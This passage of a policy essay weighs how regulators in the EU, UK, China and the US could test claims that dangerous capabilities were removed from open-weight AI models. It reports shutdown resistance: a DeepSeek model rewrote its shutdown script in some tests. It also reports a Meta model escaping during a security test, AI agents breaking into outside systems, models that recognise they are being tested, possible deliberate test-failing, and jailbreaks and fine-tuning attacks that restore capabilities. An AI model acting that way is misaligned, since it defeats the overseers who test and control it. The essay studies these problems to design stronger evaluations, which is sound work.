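The natural place for the claim is the safety report, which the Code calls a Model Report. Suppose a company has filtered virology out of its data and has set its limit for biological danger at 60 points on some test. The unfiltered version scores 72 and the filtered one 41. After the company's own fine-tuning attack, the filtered version scores 55. The report would have to contain:

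1. a detailed case that the risk is acceptable, including the safety margin, which here is the five points between 55 and 60;
2. the foreseeable conditions under which that case would collapse, such as somebody posting a ready-made collection of the missing papers;
3. a comparison of the risk with the safeguards in place and with the model pushed to its full ability;
4. all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test;
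5. a description of the filter and its limitations;
6. any available reports from the outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none.

The Code ties the depth of testing to how much the decision depends on a particular safeguard. Here the decision depends entirely on the filter, because the unfiltered version is over the limit. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, should therefore expect the company to have tested the model against a very strong attack. It could ask how many papers the attackers used, how often they repeated the run, and whether the model had a search tool. If the Office then reached 63 points with better data, the company's case would fail.

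The reporting deadline is poorly suited to open weights. Signatories owe the Office this report by the time the model goes on the market, and the Office has no duty to approve it first. If the Office thinks a provider is acting in good faith, the provider can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. An interim version must include the case for release but can leave out the test results behind it. This delay does limited harm with a closed model, but with open weights, officials might first see the results of the fine-tuning attack three weeks after anyone could download the model.

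A staged release would give the Office a better chance to act. If a developer first offers a model online in the EU, as Moonshot did elsewhere with K3.1 Pro, the model is already on the market and the Office can investigate while the weights are still private. The Office's position is weaker before any launch because, as Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) points out, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research and development.

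### The AI Office's powers and how it has used them

The AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, though models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists the powers by article:

- Article 91 lets the Office demand documents and information.
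- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and obtain access for that purpose.
- Article 93 lets it order corrective measures.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines.

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such an order couldn't retrieve copies people had already downloaded. For open weights, the fine is probably more useful, because the prospect of it can influence a developer before release. It is also much larger than California's $1 million per violation.

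Checking a removal claim properly would take staff and hardware, and the EU AI Office is short of staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36 in July. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Pour Demain and others complained that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results. Without that ability, the Office would have to judge a removal claim mostly on the developer's own figures.

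The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their extra duties. Huxiu's article puts the total number of recipients at more than 30 companies, but Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests* describes the requests to more than 30 companies as a separate set about copyright. Huxiu also notes that the Commission has not published the full list.

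The best-known requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting, says the Office acted because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. This is weak evidence that the Office would also question an unlearning claim.

No enforcement case about an open-weight model and no decision on a removal claim had become public by early December 2026, though an open-weight developer could still be among the unnamed recipients. Ofonagoro (2026), in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that EU agencies have been testing Chinese open-weight models on secure infrastructure. Chang (2026), in *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models*, says the purpose is to learn what the models can and cannot do, as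 part of a wider effort on cyber defence. The agencies are not reviewing whether the developers should have released the models.

### The United Kingdom: evidence without a permit

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that the UK had no framework aimed at advanced open-weight models, though they expected the government to introduce an AI bill that year. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. Under these arrangements, a developer in London could publish a model's weights without asking permission, and would have no official procedure for presenting a removal claim.

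The UK's main contribution is research by its AI Security Institute. The institute can test models, but it could not delay the release of Kimi K3 when it assessed that model with its American counterpart. Its researchers helped produce Deep Ignorance and the study of protein models in which reversing the filter took few resources. A minister who cited Deep Ignorance to support a removal claim would have to explain why the protein study didn't apply.

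### China: content rules and advice

China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues describe them as focused mainly on controlling content, protecting intellectual property and safeguarding users' rights, with less attention to testing for unexpected behaviour. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates content, therefore has reason to care most about what a model tells the public. Refusal training can satisfy that concern without removing any knowledge from the model.

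Tse and colleagues report that TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, recommends that developers and open-source communities cooperate more closely on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying security obligations to prevent misuse. When disclosing risks, a developer could describe what it had filtered out. But the recommendations, as reported, do not include a requirement to prove that a capability is gone. The pre-release tests in DeepSeek's policy and the Z.ai framework are much more specific.

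China could also control open releases by restricting the export of model weights, since foreigners can download anything released publicly. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a commentary from August, raises the possibility of such limits on leading models. Whether they exist is unconfirmed, and if they do, they evidently didn't stop Moonshot from putting K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, an American site, three months later.

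### The jurisdictions compared

People from the EU AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and CAICT, a Chinese state research academy, contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international list of research priorities. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call data filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". They list reliable unlearning among what researchers still need to develop, and they want developers to test models against deliberate retraining before release. The document isn't policy, but any of these governments would find it awkward to contradict it by treating unlearning as a solved problem.

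| Jurisdiction | Does the government decide on release? | Do the rules mention removal? | What proof do they require? | Has it accepted a removal claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | no prior approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model on the market | data filtering yes, unlearning no | under the voluntary Code, safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks, usually with outside evaluation | no public case |
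| United Kingdom | no specific power as of July 2025 | no specific rules as of July 2025 | none specified | no procedure for doing so as of July 2025 |
| China | unclear; limits on exporting weights are unconfirmed | not in the TC260 advice as reported | risk disclosure, as a recommendation | unclear |
| United States | no, unless an export licence requirement applies | no | none specified | no public case |

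## Proposals to tie release or legal protection to proof of safety

No government in this comparison has publicly accepted a claim that capabilities were removed from a model, but several proposals since mid-2025 would make release or some legal benefit depend on safety tests. Developers could remove capabilities to pass these tests. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, suggested giving American AI companies protection from antitrust law in exchange for regularly publishing open weights that had passed a risk evaluation.

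### Antitrust protection in exchange for open weights

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so rival labs may take a legal risk when they coordinate, even on security. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to stop the law from deterring legitimate cooperation.

In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose a safe harbour, a legal provision that protects companies from liability or penalties. Participating AI labs could work together on safety and on preventing theft and distillation, which means training a smaller model to copy a stronger one. In return, they would commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once those models passed independent risk evaluations.

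Gupta and colleagues argue that many developers build on Chinese models because American open releases are one-off events that nobody can plan around. Price also matters, because any company with servers can host a published model, and competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing.

The protection covers only antitrust, so it would not shield a lab from a lawsuit over harm done with a published model. The advocacy group Public Knowledge (2024) had raised an idea closer to such a shield in its comments to NTIA, discussing a "certification and testing safe harbor for open foundation models" alongside product liability.

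Under the Manhattan Institute's proposed trade, removing a capability would count only if it helped the model pass the evaluation. Shallow unlearning could be enough if evaluators test the weights as released, but the removal would have to be durable if they fine-tune the model first.

The release schedule also gives labs a reason to rely on unlearning. If a lab must release a model in March and the model fails its evaluation in February, the lab could miss the date, spend months retraining on filtered data, or quickly apply unlearning and ask for another test. Unlearning is the easiest way to keep the schedule, but it is also the least reliable option. A sensible version of the scheme would let a lab miss a date without penalty if its model had failed the evaluation.

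A lab that stopped publishing would presumably lose the protection, since it gets the protection in exchange for its releases. The harder case is when a model passes and someone later restores the removed capability. Ending the protection would punish a lab that had kept its word, and would hinder it from working with other labs just when they need to respond together. But if the lab keeps the protection, it loses nothing by passing with a fragile safeguard. One compromise would be to end the protection only if the lab had concealed a known weakness.

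Some critics oppose any exemption for the labs. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for one "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. If the labs can already cooperate lawfully, an exemption gives the government little to bargain with, and the labs may decline it.

*Position* (2025) would instead compel any lab releasing a frontier model to also publish a small "analog" version after a set delay. The lab would have to train both on identical data, so it could not filter the data for the open one alone. The small model would be safer mainly because it was less capable.

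### Tests, payments and tiers

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that the federal review of new models should include open ones. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt it from the tests that version 1.1 should face. He wants Congress to make reviews mandatory and ban dangerous models that fail.

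The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* objects that reviewers can examine a closed model as a defined product, whereas an open one begins "a different life" once published. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, and that this is no reason to leave them out. He is right, but that doesn't mean a model should pass because of safeguards that attackers can remove. Reviewers who expect people to modify a model need to judge the modified versions.

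Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a similar position in the company's July 2026 statement on open-weight models. He opposed banning them and called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He wrote that testing should show whether developers can reduce the risks of open models, and that nobody should decide this in advance. He sees promise in methods such as modular training, which broadly means keeping different kinds of knowledge in separable parts of a model. Under his testing proposal, only the test results would count, not a developer's claim to have removed knowledge.

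*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States has the researchers and computing power to find better ways of removing dangerous capabilities. It could then share these methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. To encourage this work, Hedlin proposes that the government set criteria for performance and safety and commit tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet them, paying only on delivery. Some federal agencies would also favour secure American open models when buying AI.

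Özcan and colleagues propose tiers in which a model becomes more open as its developer demonstrates that it is safe. Most models could stay fully open. Above a danger threshold, only credentialed researchers could download the weights, much as UK Biobank restricts access to medical data. Alternatively, researchers could use the model in a closed environment without receiving the weights. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier. They call unlearning and TAR promising but "early-stage and technically demanding". Calling TAR promising was generous even in July 2025, because Qi and colleagues had already shown how easily its protection could fail.

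Many of the companies in this debate would gain from the policies they favour. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed-model labs stand to benefit from more scrutiny of open weights. Anthropic is one of those labs, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes it as heading for a stock market listing. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good, but Amodei says protecting Anthropic from competition has never been his goal.

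Opponents of restrictions also have commercial interests. Nvidia's chief executive led an industry letter in July against restricting open weights, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Microsoft (2026), which published the letter, can earn money by hosting open models. According to Willison, Thinking Machines intends its Inkling model as a base for fine-tuning on the company's own platform. But commercial interest doesn't predict every position, since Google and OpenAI signed the letter although both depend on closed models.

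### Why removal claims might deserve legal weight

At present, a developer who removes a dangerous capability pays for the work, risks weakening the product and gets little in return. Özcan and colleagues warn that developers may underuse such protections without greater incentives. More companies would invest in removal if it led to faster approval or a share of Hedlin's fund.

Developers would invest in whichever method passes most cheaply. Suppose that filtering the data and retraining costs $50 million, that unlearning costs $100,000, and that both bring the released model down to the same score. A rule based on that score would reward developers for choosing unlearning. Rewarding the score after a serious attack instead would probably work for biology, where the Deep Ignorance attacks clearly separated filtering from the weaker method, but nobody has shown the same for hacking.

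Giving unlearning claims legal weight could also preserve the benefits of openness. A developer whose full model is too dangerous to publish could still release a safer version, which a hospital could run on its own computers and competing hosts could offer cheaply. But in some fields, such as cybersecurity, removing dangerous capabilities would also remove much of the benefit. The letter Microsoft published says that defenders need models with capabilities comparable to attackers', so a version that couldn't hack would be of limited use to them. Tiered access could give vetted defenders the full model and everyone else the safer one, but this works only if no defender leaks the weights.

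Testing individual models is less blunt than a ban. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would do little about misuse at home and would destroy the core of open access by requiring developers to check who their users are. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests allowing Chinese and American models into the American market only if they pass safety assessments.

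One objection is that the United States has no general ban on open weights, so approval would only add an official endorsement to releases developers can already make. Supporters can reply that this may change quickly. Officials have considered restricting Chinese models, and Hedlin mentions safety experts who expect a ban on open weights "before too long". A government that already had a credible test would be less likely to ban all open releases in a crisis. This is a good reason to develop the test now, but not to grant approvals before it is credible.

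Governments could get most of these benefits without treating removal as special. They could judge a model by the most dangerous version a capable attacker could produce, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss, regardless of how the developer made it safe. Effective removal would help a model pass, so developers would still have a reason to invest in it.

### Why they might not

A mistaken approval is permanent. Let *B* be the benefit of publishing now instead of waiting, *H* the added harm if the claim is false, and *p* the chance that it is false. Publishing makes sense on average only if

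p × H < B

If the benefit were $1 billion and the harm $20 billion, both invented figures, *p* would have to be below 5 percent for the expected harm to be less than the benefit. The official in the earlier example, who was 90 percent confident in each of four conditions, would put *p* at about 34 percent, which makes the expected harm $6.8 billion.

Refusing a harmless model has drawbacks too, as defenders of a release can point out, but a government can reverse a mistaken refusal the next month. *H* is small if people can already download something equally dangerous, but a developer who argues this is relying on low marginal risk and doesn't need the removal claim.

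A second worry is that developers will optimise for the official test. To pass a short fine-tuning test, for example, a developer could use the change of coordinates that Rosati and colleagues tried. Repeated submissions also make a lucky pass more likely. If each unsafe version has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck, a lab that submits five has about a 41 percent chance of getting at least one through. Labs would have a strong incentive to keep trying because tens of billions of dollars would be available from Hedlin's fund.

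Evaluators can respond by varying their attacks, keeping some of them secret and counting every failed submission. Schools have the same problem with exams and still find them useful. But a school can fail a student next year, while evaluators can't correct a mistaken pass once a model is public.

Approval may also make people more confident than the evidence justifies. Fortune (2026) reports a concern that leaving open models out of the federal review could push customers towards "government-approved" closed ones. Customers would probably also treat approval of an open model as an endorsement, so a hospital might stop using its own filters. An approval could state the attack budget and carry an expiry date, but many customers will notice only that the government approved the model. Limiting the use of approvals to government buyers, who can be required to read the terms, would reduce that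 risk.

### If foreign developers publish anyway

The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States requires of its own developers. Hedlin adds that if American companies leave the market, users elsewhere will adopt Chinese models that may be more dangerous.

This objection is strongest for capabilities that foreign open models already have, because removing those capabilities from an American model protects almost nobody. If the American model is ahead, withholding the capability keeps it out of circulation until others catch up. By the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for hacking, that would take four to seven months, long enough to repair many software flaws.

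Biology is harder to judge. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to prepare even in the best case. A few months' delay would then help very little unless defenders had already started work. The Wilson Center thinks that laboratory access, equipment, hands-on expertise and screening limit biological attacks more than a lack of model-generated text does. If it is right, publishing is less dangerous and removal less valuable than Amodei supposes.

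Export controls can deal with only part of the problem. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Lawfare), Khawam (2026) writes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The June order against Anthropic took effect within hours only because the company ran the models itself. According to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, the shutdown lasted 18 days and helped Chinese open-weight developers.

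Other authors suggest where such chokepoints might be. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China, which would slow the training of rival models. MacCarthy would stop American hosting sites and cloud companies from offering banned models, and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also describes firms that provide access to models as well placed to act. Hosting controls would matter most for huge models like Kimi K3, which few people can run at home, and would hardly affect a model that fits on a laptop. MacCarthy admits that American law cannot easily reach foreign servers.

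A removal claim can influence a foreign developer's release only if the developer wants something from the government judging the claim. Antitrust protection and Hedlin's payments are for American companies, so they would give Moonshot no reason to filter its data. Access to the American market might give it one, so MacCarthy wants that access to depend on safety compliance. He thinks this would also give the United States leverage in talks with China. If Moonshot refused to comply, its weights would still be available elsewhere.

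### A model restored after three months

Suppose evaluators set a limit of 60 on a hacking test. A lab's model scores 78, so the lab removes some of the model's hacking ability and resubmits it. The model now scores 40, which rises to 52 after the evaluators' fine-tuning attack, and the lab publishes the weights in January. In April a group with better training data brings the score back to 78 and posts the retrained model. Criminals use it to shut down a hospital chain, which loses $300 million.

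The criminals are unlikely to pay, so the hospitals bear the loss unless someone else has to compensate them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) discusses this problem in assessing a framework that would require federal testers to evaluate models before release but would not let them block the release. The institute describes liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop. The table applies each proposal to the invented case.

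| Proposal | What the lab got for passing | What officials could do in April | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Institute | it met its side of the antitrust trade | review the lab's protection | the hospitals, unless they win a negligence case |
| MacCarthy | access to the US market | ban the model from US hosts and clouds | the hospitals, plus businesses that have to replace the model |
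| Amodei | clearance to release | test later models more severely | the hospitals, unless they win a negligence case |
| Hedlin | a federal payment | stop buying the model | the hospitals, while taxpayers have paid for a safeguard that failed |
| Özcan and colleagues | a more open tier | put the next model in a stricter tier | the hospitals, unless they win a negligence case |
| Liability without a blanket safe harbour | no immunity | leave the case to the courts | the lab, if the hospitals can prove their case |

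Suing the lab would be difficult even without a formal liability shield. The hospitals would have to show that the lab acted carelessly and that its model made the attack possible, and the lab could point to the independent evaluation it had passed. A test meant only to qualify a lab for antitrust protection could therefore also protect it in a negligence case.

Another article in the Washington Examiner argues that developers should not be indefinitely liable for what unknown third parties build. That concern is fair when attackers spend millions on a method nobody could have foreseen. A government could limit liability to what the developer claimed. A lab that said its model would resist a $100,000 attack would be liable if attackers succeeded after spending $5,000, but not if they had spent $2 million. Labs would then have a reason to state honest figures, and officials could disregard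 low ones.

Hedlin's scheme could share the risk similarly if the government held back half the payment for a year. In the hospital case, the government would keep that half and could use it to compensate the victims. Neither arrangement would be enough for a biological attack that killed thousands of people, because the damages could exceed everything the developer owned.

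## How an independent tester could check a removal claim

Most of these proposals depend on an outside evaluation that nobody has fully designed. Casper and colleagues write that no standard procedure exists for testing models under tampering. In March 2026 they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks before release. But the parts of a good test are fairly well known. The table lists eight of them, with the conditions each one tests and what a developer could hide if the tester left it out.

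| Part of the check | Condition it tests | What a developer could hide without it |
|---|---|---|
| A precisely worded claim | coverage | dangerous tasks that the claim leaves out |
| A stated attack budget | durability | that the model resisted only a weak attack |
| Full access to the weights | absence, durability | knowledge that refusals conceal or retraining restores |
| A comparison model without the removal | absence | that the removal changed very little |
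| Several independent teams | durability, independent checking | a weakness that its chosen tester doesn't know how to find |
| Documents and tools supplied | no outside supply | that a search engine makes up for the missing knowledge |
| Hidden test questions | absence, coverage | that the model has learned to fail a known test |
| A published result | independent checking | successful attacks and abandoned tests |

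### From the claim to the published result

The claim "This model has no dangerous knowledge of virology" is too vague to test. A testable claim, with invented numbers, is that a biologist with 2,000 relevant papers, $20,000 of computing time and one month can't raise the model's score on a named test above 35 percent. On that test, guessing scores 25 percent and the version without the removal scores 70. Anyone who reaches 36 percent within those limits has disproved the claim. The government should choose the tasks, because a developer will tend to pick ones its model fails. The tester should also fix the tests and the pass mark before seeing any results, as the US testing centre CAISI did with its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4, according to NIST.

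The budget has to state which kinds of change the attackers may make to the model, as well as their money, time and data. Researchers have concentrated on fine-tuning, and Casper and colleagues note that nobody has seriously tested tamper-resistant methods against alternatives such as merging two models or deleting some of the weights. A model could pass every fine-tuning test and still fail against one of these other methods.

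Testers need the weights to make any such change. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside evaluators have tested leading models only through an API. Companies worry that wider access will expose their secrets, but a developer about to publish its weights risks little by sharing them with a tester first.

The developer should build a comparison model to the same recipe but without the removal, and the testers should attack both versions in the same way. The comparison model is the more sensitive of the two because it still has the dangerous knowledge. If the treated model scores 30 and the untreated one 70 before the attack, but they score 66 and 71 after it, the removal's apparent effect has shrunk from 40 points to five. If the developer filtered its data from the start, a full-size comparison model could double its training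 bill, so the testers may have to use a smaller pair. When a developer removes data only from later stages, as Moonshot did, it can train both versions from the same partly trained model. For an unlearning claim, the testers should also attack a small model that never saw the material, to measure how quickly it learns the material under the same attack.

Each team should choose its own methods, repeat its attacks and report every run, because Qi and colleagues broke TAR just by repeating its inventors' own attacks.

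The teams should then repeat the test on the released model, their best retrained version and the untreated model, giving each one relevant papers and a search tool. If the treated model does as well as the untreated one with this help, the removal hinders only people who can't find the papers. A long task, such as planning and correcting a harmless experiment over several days, would be more informative here than exam questions.

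The tester should use unpublished questions, a normal precaution against models that were trained on the test questions. NIST reports that DeepSeek V4 looked competitive with leading American models on the benchmarks in its developer's report, but did worse on several others, including a software engineering test whose tasks were not public. A developer claiming removal wants a low score instead, and could train the model to fail the published questions. The tester should also vary the format. An early version of TAR scored about 25 percent on WMDP's biology questions in the standard format, but more than 45 percent when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format.

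The published result should give the highest recovered score, the budget used to reach it and the number of attempts. It doesn't need to include the recovery method.

### What twenty failed attacks prove

Suppose 20 teams attack the model and all of them fail. Let *p* be the chance that any one team succeeds within the budget. If the teams are equally capable and their results are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is

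(1 − p)²⁰

Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the usual 95 percent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

If 20 teams all fail, the chance that another team of the same quality would succeed could still be as high as 14 percent. If the chance were any higher, 20 failures in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time. To lower this bound to 1 percent, the government would need 299 teams to all fail, and for 0.1 percent it would need 2,995.

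Even 0.1 percent may be too high once the weights are public. If 5,000 people each make one independent attempt with that chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

That is above 99 percent. A panel of 20 teams would miss such a weakness about 98 percent of the time. The figure of 5,000 is invented, but it is only one in 600 of gpt-oss-120b's monthly downloads.

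Both calculations depend heavily on the attempts being independent. If all 20 teams use the same toolkit, their failures are little more evidence than one team's, and the true bound is well above 14 percent. Attempts after release aren't fully independent either, because they will all fail if no affordable attack exists. If there is a 90 percent chance of that, the chance that any of the 5,000 attempts succeeds is at most 10 percent. But attackers can keep trying for years with methods that no tester had, so a chance that starts at 0.1 percent may grow.

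One success is enough because the first person to succeed can post the restored model for the other 4,999, and for people who never tried. A government can't count on that person to keep the model private, or on hosting sites to delete copies.

Since counting failures can't give enough assurance, testers should also record how the score changes as the budget grows. If 20 teams use ten times the stated budget and the model still scores no better than guessing, that is far better evidence for the claim than 20 teams reaching 34 percent when the limit is 35. A single success within the stated budget disproves the claim, however many other teams failed.

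### How outside evaluation works now

No outside evaluator appears to have run a check like this on a removal claim, but recent testing arrangements show how much access and independence developers will accept. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers five risk areas, including cyberattacks and biology. DeepSeek commissioned the work for a fee agreed in advance. Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

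Concordia AI tested the model with and without additional guardrails. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adapted them to the model. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points and helped most in biology. In tests of whether it would allow a shutdown, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. A test of the guarded service would therefore overstate the safety of the downloaded model, especially in biology.

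Concordia AI also found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight models in all five areas, which would put it in the lowest tier of DeepSeek's release policy. But Concordia AI worked only through an API, so it couldn't retrain the model to see whether the ranking would change. It also warns that, on some tests, the model often recognised that it was being tested. In a check of a removal claim, a model that held back because it recognised the test would seem to lack the knowledge.

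Some evaluators now work inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

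| | Concordia AI and DeepSeek | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | API only | similar to an employee's | on site, within an agreed scope |
| Payment and conflicts | DeepSeek pays a fee fixed in advance | evaluators should hold no equity in the company | rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods |
| Veto | none | none, but Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
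| Publication | Concordia AI published its report | METR publishes its results | assessors publish their own findings |

Neither company's arrangement is meant to test whether knowledge has been removed from a model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months at OpenAI to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the access much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reaches the same conclusion but praises the choice of assessors.

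A developer's power to redact a tester's report can matter as much as a power to veto it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about how much AI speeds up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers get only a narrow right to redact, and that evaluators state whether the redactions affect their conclusions. For a removal claim, a developer might reasonably redact how its filter works, but should never be able to redact the recovered score or the attack budget.

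### Who should run the test

A government institute doesn't depend on fees from the developer and can handle secret material. British and American institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3 before its weights came out, which shows that institutes can work quickly, although they did no fine-tuning. Their weakness is capacity, since a serious check needs many skilled attackers and a lot of hardware.

Accredited private firms could supply the testers. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But Anthropic pays Accenture, and a firm that depends on repeat business has a reason to stop attacking the model early. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would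 be better. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose the testers and pay them the same amount whatever they find.

Testers can have social as well as financial ties to AI developers. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would fail the independence rules that apply to accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. These ties don't show that any METR finding is wrong, but they are a good reason to use several teams with different connections. Gyges also complains that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, which is a good reason to write testers' access into law. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire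 an independent auditor every year, although the audit covers compliance with the law and not the truth of a removal claim.

An open bounty, which pays anyone who restores the capability, would attract more varied attackers than any panel. But giving strangers the weights before release would in effect release them. An unclaimed prize is also weak evidence, because the best attackers may not have tried, or may value a working attack more than the reward. A bounty would work better on a small model that has had a harmless stand-in for the dangerous subject removed by the same method. The most sensible division of work is probably for a public institute to write the hidden questions and set the pass mark, and for accredited teams to do most of the attacking.

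### Dangerous material and staged access

A thorough test brings together material that an attacker would want to steal: the removed documents, the untreated comparison model and, if an attack works, a restored model. Teams should keep this material on secure premises and delete restored models once a second team has confirmed the result. Charnock and colleagues list precautions for on-site evaluators, including vetting them, supervising their work and limiting what they take away. They note that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Teams without that security can practise on stand-in topics.

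Access can then widen in stages before anyone gets the weights. Casper and colleagues discuss services that let customers fine-tune a model on the developer's own computers. A developer using such a service as a step towards release would normally let users train on any data, because the purpose is to learn what people can make the model do. It could watch a few hundred vetted users try to restore the capability while it can still call off the release. The best attackers may avoid a service that records their work, so the users' failure to restore the capability would prove little. An unexpected recovery would be very useful to the developer.

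Other intermediate stages are less practical. A developer can keep some layers of a model on its own server and publish the rest, but this slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Running an encrypted model would hide the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than any model discussed here has.

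### When a result should expire

A test result covers one model and the attacks available on the test date. After the weights are released, whether the result has expired matters mainly when a developer wants to reuse the result for a later release or a new version. It also matters to hosting companies and government buyers who rely on the approval.

Tse and colleagues want developers to test again after certain changes to a model. A test result should also lapse when somebody publishes a stronger attack on the same kind of removal, or when a collection of the missing documents appears online. A fixed time limit of perhaps six months would cover changes that nobody noticed. Because later attacks may be stronger, the pass mark should leave a wide margin below the level the government considers dangerous.

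### The burden on small developers

Small developers can object that this testing is too slow and expensive. Twenty teams at an assumed $50,000 each would cost $1 million, which is about a quarter of the estimated computing cost of training gpt-oss-120b and far more than a university group could pay. Casper and colleagues also concede that testing tampering attacks exhaustively takes a prohibitive amount of computing. If only rich companies could afford to prove a removal claim, the rule would favour them even when a small developer's model was safer.

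The delay is easier to address than the cost, because the teams can work at the same time. A government could limit the cost by reserving the full check for models near a danger threshold. Tse and colleagues likewise propose a simplified evaluation for models far less capable than the best closed models.

To avoid the loophole in DeepSeek's tiers, the government should apply the danger threshold to the untreated version's score or, if no such version exists, to the score after a cheap standard attack. If that score is far below the threshold, the model could skip the rest of the check, and its developer wouldn't need a removal claim. For the few small developers whose models score close to the threshold, the common fund could pay for the full check.
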